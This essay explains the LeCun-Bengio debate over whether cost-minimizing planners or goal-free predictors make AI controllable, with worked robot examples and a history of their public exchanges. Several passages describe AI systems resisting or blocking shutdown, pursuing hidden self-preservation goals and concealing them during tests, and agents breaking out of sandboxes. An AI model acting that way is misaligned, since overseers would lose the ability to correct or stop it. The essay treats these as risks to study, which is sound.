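# Optimization at Inference Time: Does It Make AI Controllable or Dangerous?

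## Where optimization can happen in an AI system, and why it is disputed

Optimization means finding the option that scores best on some measure. Developers use it to train AI systems, adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until the outputs score well. Some systems also optimize at inference time, when people are using the finished system. Each time such a system has to act, it searches for the plan with the best predicted result. Two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning disagree about whether this makes AI safer. Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University and executive chairman of the company AMI Labs, wants to build future AI around inference-time search because designers would write the objectives that the search has to satisfy. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who founded the research organisation LawZero, sees capable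 systems that pursue outcomes as the main danger and proposes a system that only estimates what is true.

### Costs, world models, policies and agents

An objective is a numerical score for outcomes. Engineers often write it as a cost, which the system minimizes; a reward is a cost with the sign reversed. The task cost measures how far a predicted outcome is from the user's goal. In *World Models*, a talk at ETH Zurich, LeCun (2026) described a function that is zero when the task is done and positive when it is not. Designers can add guardrail costs, which penalize or forbid harmful predicted states.

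Scoring an outcome before it happens requires a prediction, which a world model supplies. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun defines a world model as one that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action the system might take. Including the action makes the model useful for planning. An astronomer's model of the planets also makes predictions, but people can't use it to plan because they can't move the planets.

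Suppose a hospital robot has to carry medicines down a corridor where a visitor is standing. Its program considers three plans. Each plan's task cost is the predicted delivery time in seconds, and its guardrail cost is 1,000 for any predicted contact with a person.

| Plan | Predicted outcome | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight ahead | Arrives in 20 seconds, brushing against the visitor | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
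| Go round, close to the wall | Arrives in 28 seconds, touching nobody | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Wait until the visitor leaves | Arrives in 90 seconds, touching nobody | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The program picks the route by the wall. If the hospital later decides that robots should keep a metre away from people, it can add a cost of 100 for passing closer than that. Waiting then becomes the lowest-cost plan, without any retraining. But such a system can also go wrong. If a cable lies along the wall and neither cost covers cables, the robot drives over it. And if the visitor steps back towards the wall, the guardrail cost of zero was wrong, because it was based on a false prediction that there would be no collision.

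A program that chooses actions this way is a planner. The robot could instead run a learned policy, a network that maps the camera image straight to a movement without comparing options. Developers can train such a network on a slow planner's choices so that it produces the answer the search would have found in a single pass, which the field calls amortization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses "policy" for both the planner and the network, and describes the network's version as implicit planning.

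The same authors define an agent as something that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. They treat agency as a matter of degree. It grows with how goal-directed the system is, how much it knows, how well it reasons, and what actions are open to it, which they call its affordances. In their example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but have no affordances. The hospital robot is an agent by this definition, though a weak one.

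### Three places where a system can optimize

In training, an algorithm changes a network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its outputs score better. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a search for a function that does well on a training objective. They name two objectives for today's general-purpose systems: predicting how a text continues and producing answers that human raters like. In reinforcement learning, where the system's own behaviour earns the reward, the search is over possible policies. The search ends when training does, and the trained network may not compare options at all. The training objective need not appear anywhere inside it.

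At inference, a program searches over candidate plans or outputs while the weights stay fixed. LeCun stressed in Zurich that the objective, or cost function, in his design is used for this search and plays no part in learning. A network that sends every input through a fixed number of layers uses the same amount of computation on easy and hard problems, whereas a search can run longer on hard ones. The slides for his earlier Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), list many search methods, from following gradients to exploring a tree of possible actions. With any of these methods, the objective is in a known part of the program, where people can read and change it.

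Optimization could also occur inside the trained network. During training, the weights might encode a procedure for comparing options against some goal, which researchers call an inner optimizer. Nobody wrote the procedure or its goal, so the goal may differ from the training objective. Bengio and colleagues recount a well-known experiment in which a video game agent earned reward only for collecting a coin, which always lay at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. So an agent can learn the wrong target even when the training objective is correct. The experiment does not show that the network was searching, since a fixed habit of heading for the end of the level would produce the same behavior.

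In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) name an inner optimizer as a remaining concern for their own proposal. It could give coherent explanations in general while biasing the answers on which safety depends. They use a wider term, implicit agency, for goal-directed behaviour that emerges from training without any designer specifying it, whether or not a search produces it.

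### Where familiar systems fit

A strong chess engine optimizes at inference by exploring a tree of moves and replies. The tree grows exponentially, so in LeCun's account one component proposes promising moves, and another evaluates the resulting positions and prunes the rest. In systems such as Google's AlphaZero, training produced these components by tracing each win or loss back to individual moves. Without the tree search, the network can still propose a move instantly, but the move alone does not show whether the network works through future positions somewhere in its weights.

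Many factory controllers use model predictive control, a method with roots in the 1960s. The controller predicts how temperatures and pressures will respond to different valve settings, picks the settings whose predicted results best meet its objective, and plans again when new measurements arrive. In the classical form, engineers write the model's equations, so all the optimization happens at inference. LeCun calls the multistep version of his architecture identical to this method. He adds a learned world model for things like turbojets and chemical plants, which nobody can reduce to a few equations. Decades of industrial use support the claim that such controllers can be predictable. But a plant controller has a short list of valves and a model that engineers have tested against that one plant, and a general-purpose assistant would have neither.

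Choosing the best of n sampled answers is a simpler case. For example, a language model writes sixteen answers to a question, a second network scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. LeCun calls this a very primitive form of search. It needs no world model, because the scorer rates the text itself rather than its predicted effects. The score is a measurable proxy for what the designers want, and the program is far more likely to find an answer that the scorer overrates with sixteen thousand samples than with sixteen.

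The leading language models of 2026, which reason at length before answering, are harder to classify. They are clearly optimized in training, where developers can automatically check outputs such as programs or proofs and reward the correct ones. But the two sides describe their behaviour at inference differently. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LeCun holds that a pure language model performs no search, and that long reasoning is a trick for extracting more computation from it. Bengio and colleagues count a chain of thought as explicit reasoning, and regard reasoning and planning as essentially optimization problems. Each description has some merit. No outside program has to compare the alternatives, but the model often tries one approach in its written reasoning, then drops it for another. It does so by a standard that is stored in its weights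 and that no designer wrote.

In his 2024 slides, LeCun also gave a mathematical reason for thinking language models uncontrollable. If each token has a probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. The formula assumes that every token carries the same independent risk and that no later token can repair an earlier error. The second assumption fails for a model that checks its own work, and more computation at inference has improved results in practice. LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI can now prove theorems and pass professional exams, though robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese news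 report. The case that language models are hard to control now has to rest mainly on their lack of an explicit objective that people can inspect and edit.

### The two positions

LeCun holds that safety should come from the structure of the system. Developers make today's language models safer by fine-tuning them, or training them further on examples of good behaviour, but he argues that some prompt will always get around this. A planner of his design can produce an action only by minimizing the task cost and the guardrail costs together, so he thinks a hostile prompt would have nothing to break. The 2024 slides call such systems potentially "safe by construction". He considers it more dangerous for a system to act without predicting the consequences. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) covers a talk in which he said almost all current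 AI agents have this fault. He attributes fears of a machine takeover to people projecting human nature onto machines, and argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate and that humans will design the goals. A 2026 article by Forlini is headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

Bengio argues that the risk comes from building AI to pursue outcomes. People cannot write down everything they care about, and a capable optimizer will exploit what they leave out. Almost any goal also favours the same instrumental subgoals, such as staying switched on or gaining power, because they help achieve it. Bengio and colleagues grant that a perfectly specified safety goal would remove most of this risk, but they expect real safety goals to conflict with the main goal and to contain loopholes. Their alternative, Scientist AI, is built around a Predictor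 that gives the probability that a statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor gives a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Training fits these probabilities to a fixed body of data and never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. When people want the system to act, ordinary program code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, decides what to do using rules that people can audit.

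Despite their dispute, LeCun and Bengio both propose a learned component that predicts and a separate, visible component that decides. Both also want to move away from reinforcement learning, though LeCun would keep it only for correcting the system when a plan turns out differently from the prediction. Bengio accepts some optimization, since fitting the Predictor to its data is optimization, but he leaves out of the Predictor any preference among futures and any pressure towards the preferred one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could make an agent out of Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal and feeding in the results, which would restore both the preference and the pressure.

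### What the dispute turns on

Part of the disagreement is about whether a stated objective can be complete enough. LeCun compares writing objectives to making laws, which people have long done for one another and for "superhuman entities". Bengio and colleagues use the same comparison to argue the opposite, since corporate lawyers find ways to obey the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. Laws work tolerably well largely because legislators can amend them after someone exploits a gap. The analogy therefore supports LeCun only if the first failures are survivable and the system still accepts a new objective afterwards.

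Even with a complete objective, a planner can injure somebody if its predictions are wrong, because guardrail objectives apply to predicted states and the planner may satisfy all of them only in its forecasts. LeCun's slides list planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve. Bengio and colleagues also limit their safety argument. They state it relative to what the available data support, and they exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

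Unwanted subgoals can arise even if machines have no desires. If someone switches the hospital robot off halfway down the corridor, the medicines never arrive and the task cost stays high. Suppose the world model represents the switch, the robot has an easy way to keep people from using it, and no cost term penalizes doing so. The search will then favour a plan that blocks access to the switch. LeCun's remark about intelligence and domination does not address this problem, though the well-designed guardrails he promises might. An ordinary factory controller has no model of its own off switch and no action that could keep people from using it, so its good record is weak evidence either way.

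AI systems also differ in how well people can inspect the process. A planner can log each plan it considered, with the predicted result and score, so an auditor can see why the robot kept to the wall. With a learned policy, the auditor sees only the action. But LeCun wants world models to predict in an abstract representation that drops unpredictable detail, and a person reading a log of these representations may not be able to recognise a visitor or a cable. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to give its intermediate reasoning as plain-language statements, each with a probability, but concede that a network may hold beliefs that it cannot express that way.

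## The public exchanges between LeCun and Bengio, 2019 to 2026

LeCun and Bengio have argued about AI risk in public since 2019, often in the comments under Facebook posts. Both have changed some of their claims, and LeCun never answered several of Bengio's objections.

### The 2019 Facebook thread

In September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator", an opinion piece in *Scientific American*. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun, who then worked at Facebook, shared the piece on the site, and a long argument followed. A transcript appears in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

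One commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because a shutdown would stop it from making money. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, added a small mathematical example in which a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee disables a person who might switch it off. Bengio asked LeCun what he thought of Russell's point. LeCun replied five times, and other people answered three of those replies.

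| LeCun's reply | Answers in the thread |
|---|---|
| Once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off | None |
| Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms | Richard Mallah: there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective. Russell: people already build machines with the wrong objectives |
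| Designers can add terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appears | Bengio: a system smarter than people might foil the attempt, and there might be little time to react |
| Machines are physical objects, and people can attack them | None |
| A second machine built only to stop a rogue one would win, given similar computing power | Russell called a similar idea of Zador's terrifying. Bengio took Russell to mean that the defenders would carry weapons and could have faulty objectives too |

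The reply about the delivered coffee is a large concession, because the robot still has a reason to protect itself until the coffee arrives. Olds's stock-market system would always have such a reason, because it never reaches a point where it has made enough money.

LeCun's main argument was that engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas people can influence one another's aims only indirectly, through education and laws. He pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that this proved his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both were right about the facts, since Facebook's engineers chose a bad measure and then replaced it. But the software had no means of stopping them, so the example doesn't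 show what would happen with a system that could interfere.

By the end LeCun had conceded that designing good objectives is hard and that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives. He concluded that people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how likely people are to accidentally build a system that has a bad objective they cannot modify and enough power to threaten humanity.

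Bengio acted mostly as a mediator. He summarized the dispute as being about whether people can handle the gap between a machine's objective and human values. He thought they probably could in future, but wasn't sure. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success while Russell was not, so part of the dispute would be about how much risk to accept. He agreed with LeCun that designers have much more control over machines than over people. He also warned that a single greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous AI, a danger the others had hardly discussed.

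Bengio's most technical objection was about learned objectives. LeCun had said that part of an autonomous system's objective would have to be trainable, and that if an AI became too clever for people to set its objectives, they could build an equally powerful AI to set them. He compared this second AI to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell real examples, such as photographs, from fakes produced by a generator. Bengio answered that learned judges of this kind tend to be biased. If engineers freeze the discriminator and keep training the generator against it, the generator ends up producing one kind of output that happens to score well. He added that in some forms of reinforcement learning, where a "critic" network estimates how well the system is doing, engineers use the critic to reduce noise in training and avoid making it the objective.

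LeCun did not reply to this objection. It also bears on his later design, because a guardrail cost that has to recognise an injured person in a camera image must contain a learned network. He also did not answer Bengio's closing comment that more powerful agents find it easier to exploit a faulty objective and do more damage when they do, which leaves less time to correct the objective.

Alex Turner, who was working in 2019 on a mathematical proof of when agents seek power, later said both sides were confused. He thought they should have specified the environment and the objectives an agent might plausibly have, and then asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy. Russell and Zador did talk past each other. Russell had described one invented task in which disabling the human is optimal. Zador replied that killing people would be the best strategy in almost no realistic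 scenario, which could be true without affecting Russell's example. Turner has since rejected an assumption behind his own early work, that the reward used in training specifies the trained system's goal.

### The 2023 debates

By 2023 Bengio was arguing against LeCun outright. He explained the change in an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He had known the arguments about loss of control for more than a decade and had read Russell's book in 2019, but he told himself that AI powerful enough to pose that risk was very far off. He wanted to feel good about his work on making AI smarter. After ChatGPT came out, he was too concerned for his children to keep ignoring the arguments.

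The two met on 22 June 2023 at a Munk Debate, part of a Canadian series of public debates. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, while LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. In an interview with The Hub beforehand, LeCun said people would build machines to be "subservient to us" and without any desire to dominate.

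Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, summarised the speakers' positions while admitting a strong bias towards Bengio's side. LeCun accepted that AI could one day surpass people, but he put the risk of extinction as low as that from an asteroid, because people would not build unsafe AI and well-meaning users would have better AI than malicious ones. Bengio thought superhuman AI might arrive within 5 to 20 years. Von Wendt at first reported that Bengio put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10 to 50%. Bengio corrected this in the comments, explaining that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop.

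Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Afterwards the figures were 64% and 36%, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a win for LeCun's side because of this three-point shift. But the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and von Wendt could not find out how many people had replied. A shift that small could be due entirely to which audience members replied.

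One exchange on stage showed how much the two agree. LeCun argued that engineers would make AI safe by trial and correction as the technology slowly improved. According to *Munk debate on AI*, Bengio answered that by proposing solutions LeCun was admitting there was a problem to fix. Bengio's point is fair, and LeCun's own comments in 2019 support it. But LeCun could accept it and still reject the motion, since engineers also have to solve safety problems in aircraft and nobody calls aviation an existential threat. They disagree about whether the early failures will be small enough to learn from.

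They argued again on Facebook that October, after LeCun asked experts who did not believe in extinction threats to speak up. According to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*, Bengio warned about misuse and about AI systems whose drive to preserve themselves could threaten people. LeCun called the doomsday threats imaginary and said that open-source collaboration would keep AI under control. Open release might spread power more widely, but it would also let more people remove the safeguards, the danger Bengio had raised in 2019.

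LeCun has also played down his disagreement with Bengio. In a Facebook discussion quoted in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, he told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that neither Bengio nor Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson pointed out that Bengio had signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

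### February 2026

By early 2026 each man was promoting his own design. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026) summarises a January panel at Davos, where Bengio proposed training AI to make honest predictions, as scientific laws do, without bias towards particular outcomes. On 5 February both spoke at a workshop on world models in Montreal, and an attendee published notes as *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026). Bengio presented a predictor with no goals. When someone asked whether removing agency would limit what the system could do, he answered that people could build agents on top of the predictor and that humans would then control the agency. LeCun repeated that no prompt can get round his guardrails.

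On the panel that followed, LeCun and Bengio took the same side. Alessandro Lazaric, defending reinforcement learning, asked why a learned policy should handle new situations any worse than a world model. LeCun replied that a model of the world is far simpler than a function that gives the right action in every situation. Bengio agreed, and said that a system with a model can optimize at run time when it meets a situation its policy was not trained on. He therefore accepts that inference-time optimization makes a system more capable.

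About two weeks later, both appeared at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi. LeCun questioned claims that superintelligence was close (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, 2026). He then criticized Bengio's talk in a Facebook post, which the blog article *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* quotes. LeCun paraphrased Bengio as saying that AI should be modeled on an idealized human scientist and make predictions without any goal, because goals would give it dangerous drives and desires.

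LeCun rejected the premise, writing that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that language models are "intrinsically unsafe", but thought this was because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He recommended the opposite of Bengio's approach: AI systems that "can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them". Those goals would include guardrails, which the system would have to obey by construction.

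Bengio replied that he objects to implicit goals, which a system picks up in training without anyone choosing them. He added that people can use a non-agentic probability estimator to build an agent. The machine-learning researcher Balázs Kégl said that predictions always have goals, whether explicit or implicit.

Much of this was a disagreement about the word "goal". At the Montreal workshop Bengio had said that his predictor's only goal is to be the most faithful explanation of its data. LeCun would call that an objective. Bengio denies only that the predictor should have preferences about what happens in the world. A weather forecast is useful to a farmer even though the forecasting program has no preference for rain, because the farmer supplies the goal. LeCun is right that somebody has to supply a goal before a prediction leads to any action, but that goal need not be inside the predictor.

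Kégl's remark raises a more serious difficulty, because if a goal can be implicit, engineers cannot show that a predictor has none just by pointing out that they never gave it one. Bengio accepts this, and he restricts how the predictor learns in order to keep such goals from forming. Whether the restrictions work is a question about training that definitions cannot settle.

Despite their agreement about language models, they also differ on whether these models have goals. Bengio told the workshop that current models acquire hidden goals such as self-preservation, partly by imitating human text and partly through training on human approval. LeCun also attributes self-preserving behavior to imitation, but says the models have no objectives. On LeCun's account, a model should protect itself mainly where a person in the training text would have done so, whereas on Bengio's account it should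 pursue its hidden goals in unfamiliar settings too, and might conceal them during tests.

LeCun treated the lack of an objective as reassuring in the 2019 thread. He wrote that engineers train AI systems in advance and that the systems then carry out their tasks without regard to the objective, so they cannot spontaneously depart from their original behaviour. In 2026 he said language models are unsafe because they lack objectives. The two statements are compatible if in 2019 he meant narrow systems, such as programs that label photographs, which have little human misbehaviour to imitate. In that case, the danger comes from what the model has learned to imitate, and adding an objective would help only if the search controls what the system does.

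The post also leaves out LeCun's 2019 requirement that people be able to change the objective later. A machine that can do nothing but fulfil its current goals will accept new ones only if those goals, or a separate mechanism, make it do so.

Bengio's reply objected only to implicit goals, but in 2025 he and his colleagues had also warned about explicit goals, because people leave things out of them. The cost functions in LeCun's design are explicit, so the objection to implicit goals applies only to the parts that are learned. The 2025 warning applies to the cost functions themselves, and LeCun's only answer in his post is that the objectives must include guardrails.

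### Statements from later in 2026

In the April interview, Wiblin suggested to Bengio that Scientist AI was more compatible with agency than people had realised. Bengio agreed and said the misunderstanding was partly his fault, because he had stressed non-agentic predictors so heavily in his talks. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, had already described non-agentic AI as a possible path to safe agents, so he was not inventing a new position to answer LeCun.

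Bengio then explained how people could use the predictor to choose actions. They would ask it how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and the answers would yield a policy. This is close to LeCun's task and guardrail objectives, and both men would now build systems that act on stated goals. Bengio focuses on training a predictor that has no incentive to give misleading answers, while LeCun relies on the guardrails.

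They still disagree widely about how much risk is tolerable. Bengio told Wiblin that even a 1% chance of everyone dying was unacceptable, though he acknowledged that he might be wrong and everything might turn out fine. He also said he now thought a small group using AI to seize power was more likely than an accidental loss of control, because he could see a technical way to prevent the loss of control. LeCun's guardrails would not prevent such a seizure either, because whoever controls the system writes its cost functions.

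In an interview published on 1 October, LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems, and called the incidents entirely preventable. He said the agents had done exactly what people asked and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. Better sandboxes might well have stopped the agents. But if the agents did as they were told, the instructions did not rule out something the companies did not want, which is what Russell and Bengio mean by a misspecified goal. LeCun's remarks are also hard to reconcile with his claim in February that language models are dangerous because they have no objectives.

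In Seoul on 12 October he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction. The Korean news site iNews24 reported him as saying that today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity, that its progress will be gradual, and that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Yet in Montreal he had said that some prompt will always defeat fine-tuning. He may mean that fine-tuning is good enough for systems too weak to do great harm. If so, his confidence about present models may not extend to more capable ones.

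## How a cost-minimizing planner chooses its actions

LeCun's argument that people can control an AI system through its costs depends on how the system turns those costs into actions. LeCun (2022) described the system's design in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and said that almost all of its ideas came from earlier work. The design is a form of model predictive control in which the system learns its world model, and part of its cost, from data.

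### The planning loop

The planner repeats one cycle each time it acts. For the hospital robot in the corridor, the cycle would go like this:

1. An encoder turns the camera image into a state, a list of numbers that represents the robot and its surroundings.
2. A component called the actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as forward, left, forward.
3. The world model predicts the state after the first action, then uses that prediction to work out the state after the second, and so on.
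4. The cost module scores the predicted states and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total. Prediction and scoring then repeat until the planner finds a sequence with a low cost.
6. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few.
7. The camera takes a new image and the planner starts again.

Written as a formula, the planner looks for the actions a_1 to a_T that

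```
minimize   the sum over t = 1, ..., T of  [ C(s_t) + w_1·G_1(s_t) + ... + w_k·G_k(s_t) ]

where      s_0 = Enc(x)   and   s_t = Pred(s_(t-1), a_t)
```

x is the camera image, Enc is the encoder and Pred is the world model. s_t is the predicted state after t actions, and T is the planning horizon, the number of actions the planner looks ahead. C is the task cost, G_1 to G_k are the guardrail costs, and the weights w_1 to w_k set how much each guardrail cost counts relative to the task cost. The planner changes only the actions during the search.

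In LeCun's 2024 slides, the task cost applies only to the final state, but the guardrail costs apply to every state along the way. If the robot bumps into the visitor halfway and then reaches the ward, the collision still adds to the plan's total cost.

Planning again after each action limits the effect of wrong predictions. Each prediction builds on the one before, so errors accumulate, and by the tenth step the visitor's predicted position may be off by a metre. A robot that carries out only the first action and then looks again relies mostly on the early predictions, which tend to be the most accurate.

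The visitor may stand still, step left or step right, so a single prediction isn't always enough. The 2022 design gives the world model extra inputs, called latent variables, which represent what the camera image doesn't determine. Each setting of these variables produces a different predicted future. With three possibilities at every step, a ten-step plan has 59,049 possible outcomes, so the planner has to sample or prune them. Designers can make it minimize either the average cost or the worst-case cost. Suppose the 28-second route by the wall carries a 1% chance of a collision, which would add 1,000 to its cost. The route's average cost is 38, lower than the 90 for waiting, but a planner that minimizes the worst-case cost would wait.

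### The architecture of 2022

LeCun's paper divides the system into six modules: a perception module (which contains the encoder), a world model, an actor, a cost module, a short-term memory that stores states and their costs, and a configurator that sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

The cost module combines two kinds of cost. Designers hard-wire one of them, the intrinsic cost. In a robot, it might cover excessive force, dangerous heat and a low battery, and LeCun also suggests social terms that would make human pain unpleasant to the robot. *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a summary from Meta AI, where he then worked, adds violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints, which resemble the guardrails in his later talks. LeCun wanted to prevent learning or outside modification from changing the intrinsic cost, so that the system could not drift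 towards bad behaviour.

The other kind of cost comes from the critic, a network that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. In the simplest version, a training program takes an old state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost recorded some time later, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error of its prediction. The critic helps the planner account for costs that arise after its plan ends. For example, if a plan covers ten seconds and the battery will run out in an hour, a trained critic can assign a high cost to driving away from the charger without the planner having to simulate the whole hour.

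For a predicted state s, the total is

```
C(s) = u_1·IC_1(s) + ... + u_k·IC_k(s) + v_1·TC_1(s) + ... + v_l·TC_l(s)
```

where the IC terms are intrinsic costs and the TC terms come from the critic. The configurator sets the weights u and v, which lets the system concentrate on different subgoals at different times. But this makes the intrinsic cost less permanent than it sounds. No training can alter an intrinsic term, but a configurator that set its weight to zero would switch it off. The 2024 slides call guardrails immutable, and that would protect people only if the weights were fixed too.

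The architecture also plans at several levels of detail. A robot that chose a movement a hundred times a second would need a sequence of 3.6 million movements for a ten-hour journey, far too many to optimize at once. LeCun's slides from Brown in April 2026 give the example of someone in a New York University office who wants to be in Paris. The top level minimizes the distance to Paris, and its plan begins with getting to the airport. The level below minimizes the distance to the airport by going down to the street and taking a taxi. Higher levels predict further ahead in less detail, and each level has its own guardrails.

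In the 2022 paper, a high-level "action" is a condition that the predicted state at the level below should satisfy, and a cost measures how far that state is from satisfying it. LeCun would prefer to optimize all the levels jointly, because a planner that works strictly from the top down may settle on going to the airport before finding that there are no taxis. Either way, the system produces subgoals that no person wrote. Going to the airport is harmless, but Bengio's worry about instrumental subgoals concerns the same mechanism.

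For familiar tasks, the paper also proposes amortizing the planner's choices into a policy.

### Searching for a low-cost plan

LeCun's 2022 paper allows any search method but focuses mainly on gradients. A gradient measures how much the total cost would rise or fall if each action changed slightly. The planner computes it by working backwards from the cost through the world model to the actions, the same kind of calculation used in training to adjust a network's weights.

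Suppose the hospital robot has to stop at a door 2 metres ahead, and the planner is choosing how far to drive in a single action. The task cost is the square of the remaining distance. Driving 1 metre gives a cost of 1, and the slope at that point is −2, so driving further lowers the cost. If the planner adjusts the distance by a tenth of the slope, the drive lengthens to 1.2 metres and the cost falls to 0.64. The planner repeats this step until the cost barely falls.

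Gradients are less useful where the cost jumps. If a guardrail cost is zero up to a threshold and 100 beyond it, its slope is zero on both sides, so the gradient does not indicate that the threshold is near. Designers can make the cost rise gradually instead, or use a search method that does not need gradients.

One of these, the cross-entropy method, draws random plans from a bell curve, keeps the lowest-cost ones, fits a new bell curve to them, and repeats. Suppose a visitor is standing beyond the door, so the designers add a guardrail cost of 100 for any predicted stopping point more than 2.5 metres ahead. The program draws six plans from the first curve, which has a mean of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 1 metre. For simplicity, the world model predicts that the robot will stop exactly where the action sends it.

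| Distance to drive (metres) | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total | Among the three cheapest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (backwards) | 5.29 | 0 | 5.29 | No |
| 0.4 | 2.56 | 0 | 2.56 | No |
| 0.9 | 1.21 | 0 | 1.21 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 2.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 2.8 | 0.64 | 100 | 100.64 | No |

The three lowest-cost plans have a mean of 1.53 metres and a standard deviation of 0.53, which define the curve for the second round. Over several rounds, the samples should gather near 2 metres. Without the guardrail, the 2.8-metre drive would have replaced the 0.9-metre one, raising the new mean to 2.17 metres.

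In a real planner, each sample is a whole sequence of actions, with a separate curve for every component of every action. According to *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026), a search this broad can amplify the model's errors because it tends to select plans whose learned cost is unreliable.

### The robot trials of V-JEPA 2

LeCun and his colleagues at Meta tried this kind of planning on physical robots in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025). They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video, and the network learned to predict an abstract representation of the missing parts instead of their pixels. LeCun calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

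Ordinary video does not show which action a robot took, so the team then trained a world model on under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, along with data on how its gripper moved. The recordings included failed attempts, and the team gave the model no rewards or task descriptions.

People set the robot's goal by giving it a photograph of the desired result. The cost is the distance between the representation of the predicted scene and that of the photograph, and the planner minimizes it with the cross-entropy method. Assran and colleagues tested it on arms in two laboratories, neither of which appeared in the robot recordings. They ran each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared the planner with Octo, a learned policy that they had trained further on recordings of the same type of arm. The table gives the average success rate over the two laboratories.

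| Task | Octo (learned policy) | V-JEPA 2 (planner) |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

The planner matched or beat the policy on every task, but ten trials give only a rough estimate. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate between about 45% and 97%. Surprisingly, the planner completed the full pick-and-place more often than the grasp alone, perhaps because it received more help. For grasping it had a single goal photograph, but for pick-and-place the researchers did the high-level planning themselves by adding a photograph of the object in the gripper and another of the object near its destination.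 The program switched from the first photograph to the second after 4 steps, and to the last after 10 more.

Planning with V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action on one graphics card. Assran and colleagues ran the same search with Cosmos, a world model that generates video. It took 4 minutes per action while trying a tenth as many candidates, so V-JEPA 2 evaluated candidates about 150 times as fast. Cosmos also failed every pick-and-place trial. But the 18 steps of a pick-and-place would take V-JEPA 2 almost five minutes to compute, which is far too slow for a robot working among people.

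In these small tasks, the arm handled one object on a table, and each action could move the gripper at most about 13 centimetres. In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner looked only one action ahead. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, since the model had to infer from the image which direction each movement would take. In one reaching test, the cost was lowest for a movement of about 5 centimetres when the correct one was about 10. Replanning can correct such an error, because the arm can cover the remaining distance with its next actions.

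The planner in these trials minimized only the distance to the photograph and had no guardrail costs. The researchers did limit the size of the movements the search could consider, but they did so because large movements were rare in the training data. The trials therefore support LeCun's claim that people can steer a planner by changing its goal, but they do not test his claim that guardrails make it safe.

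### The planners of 2026

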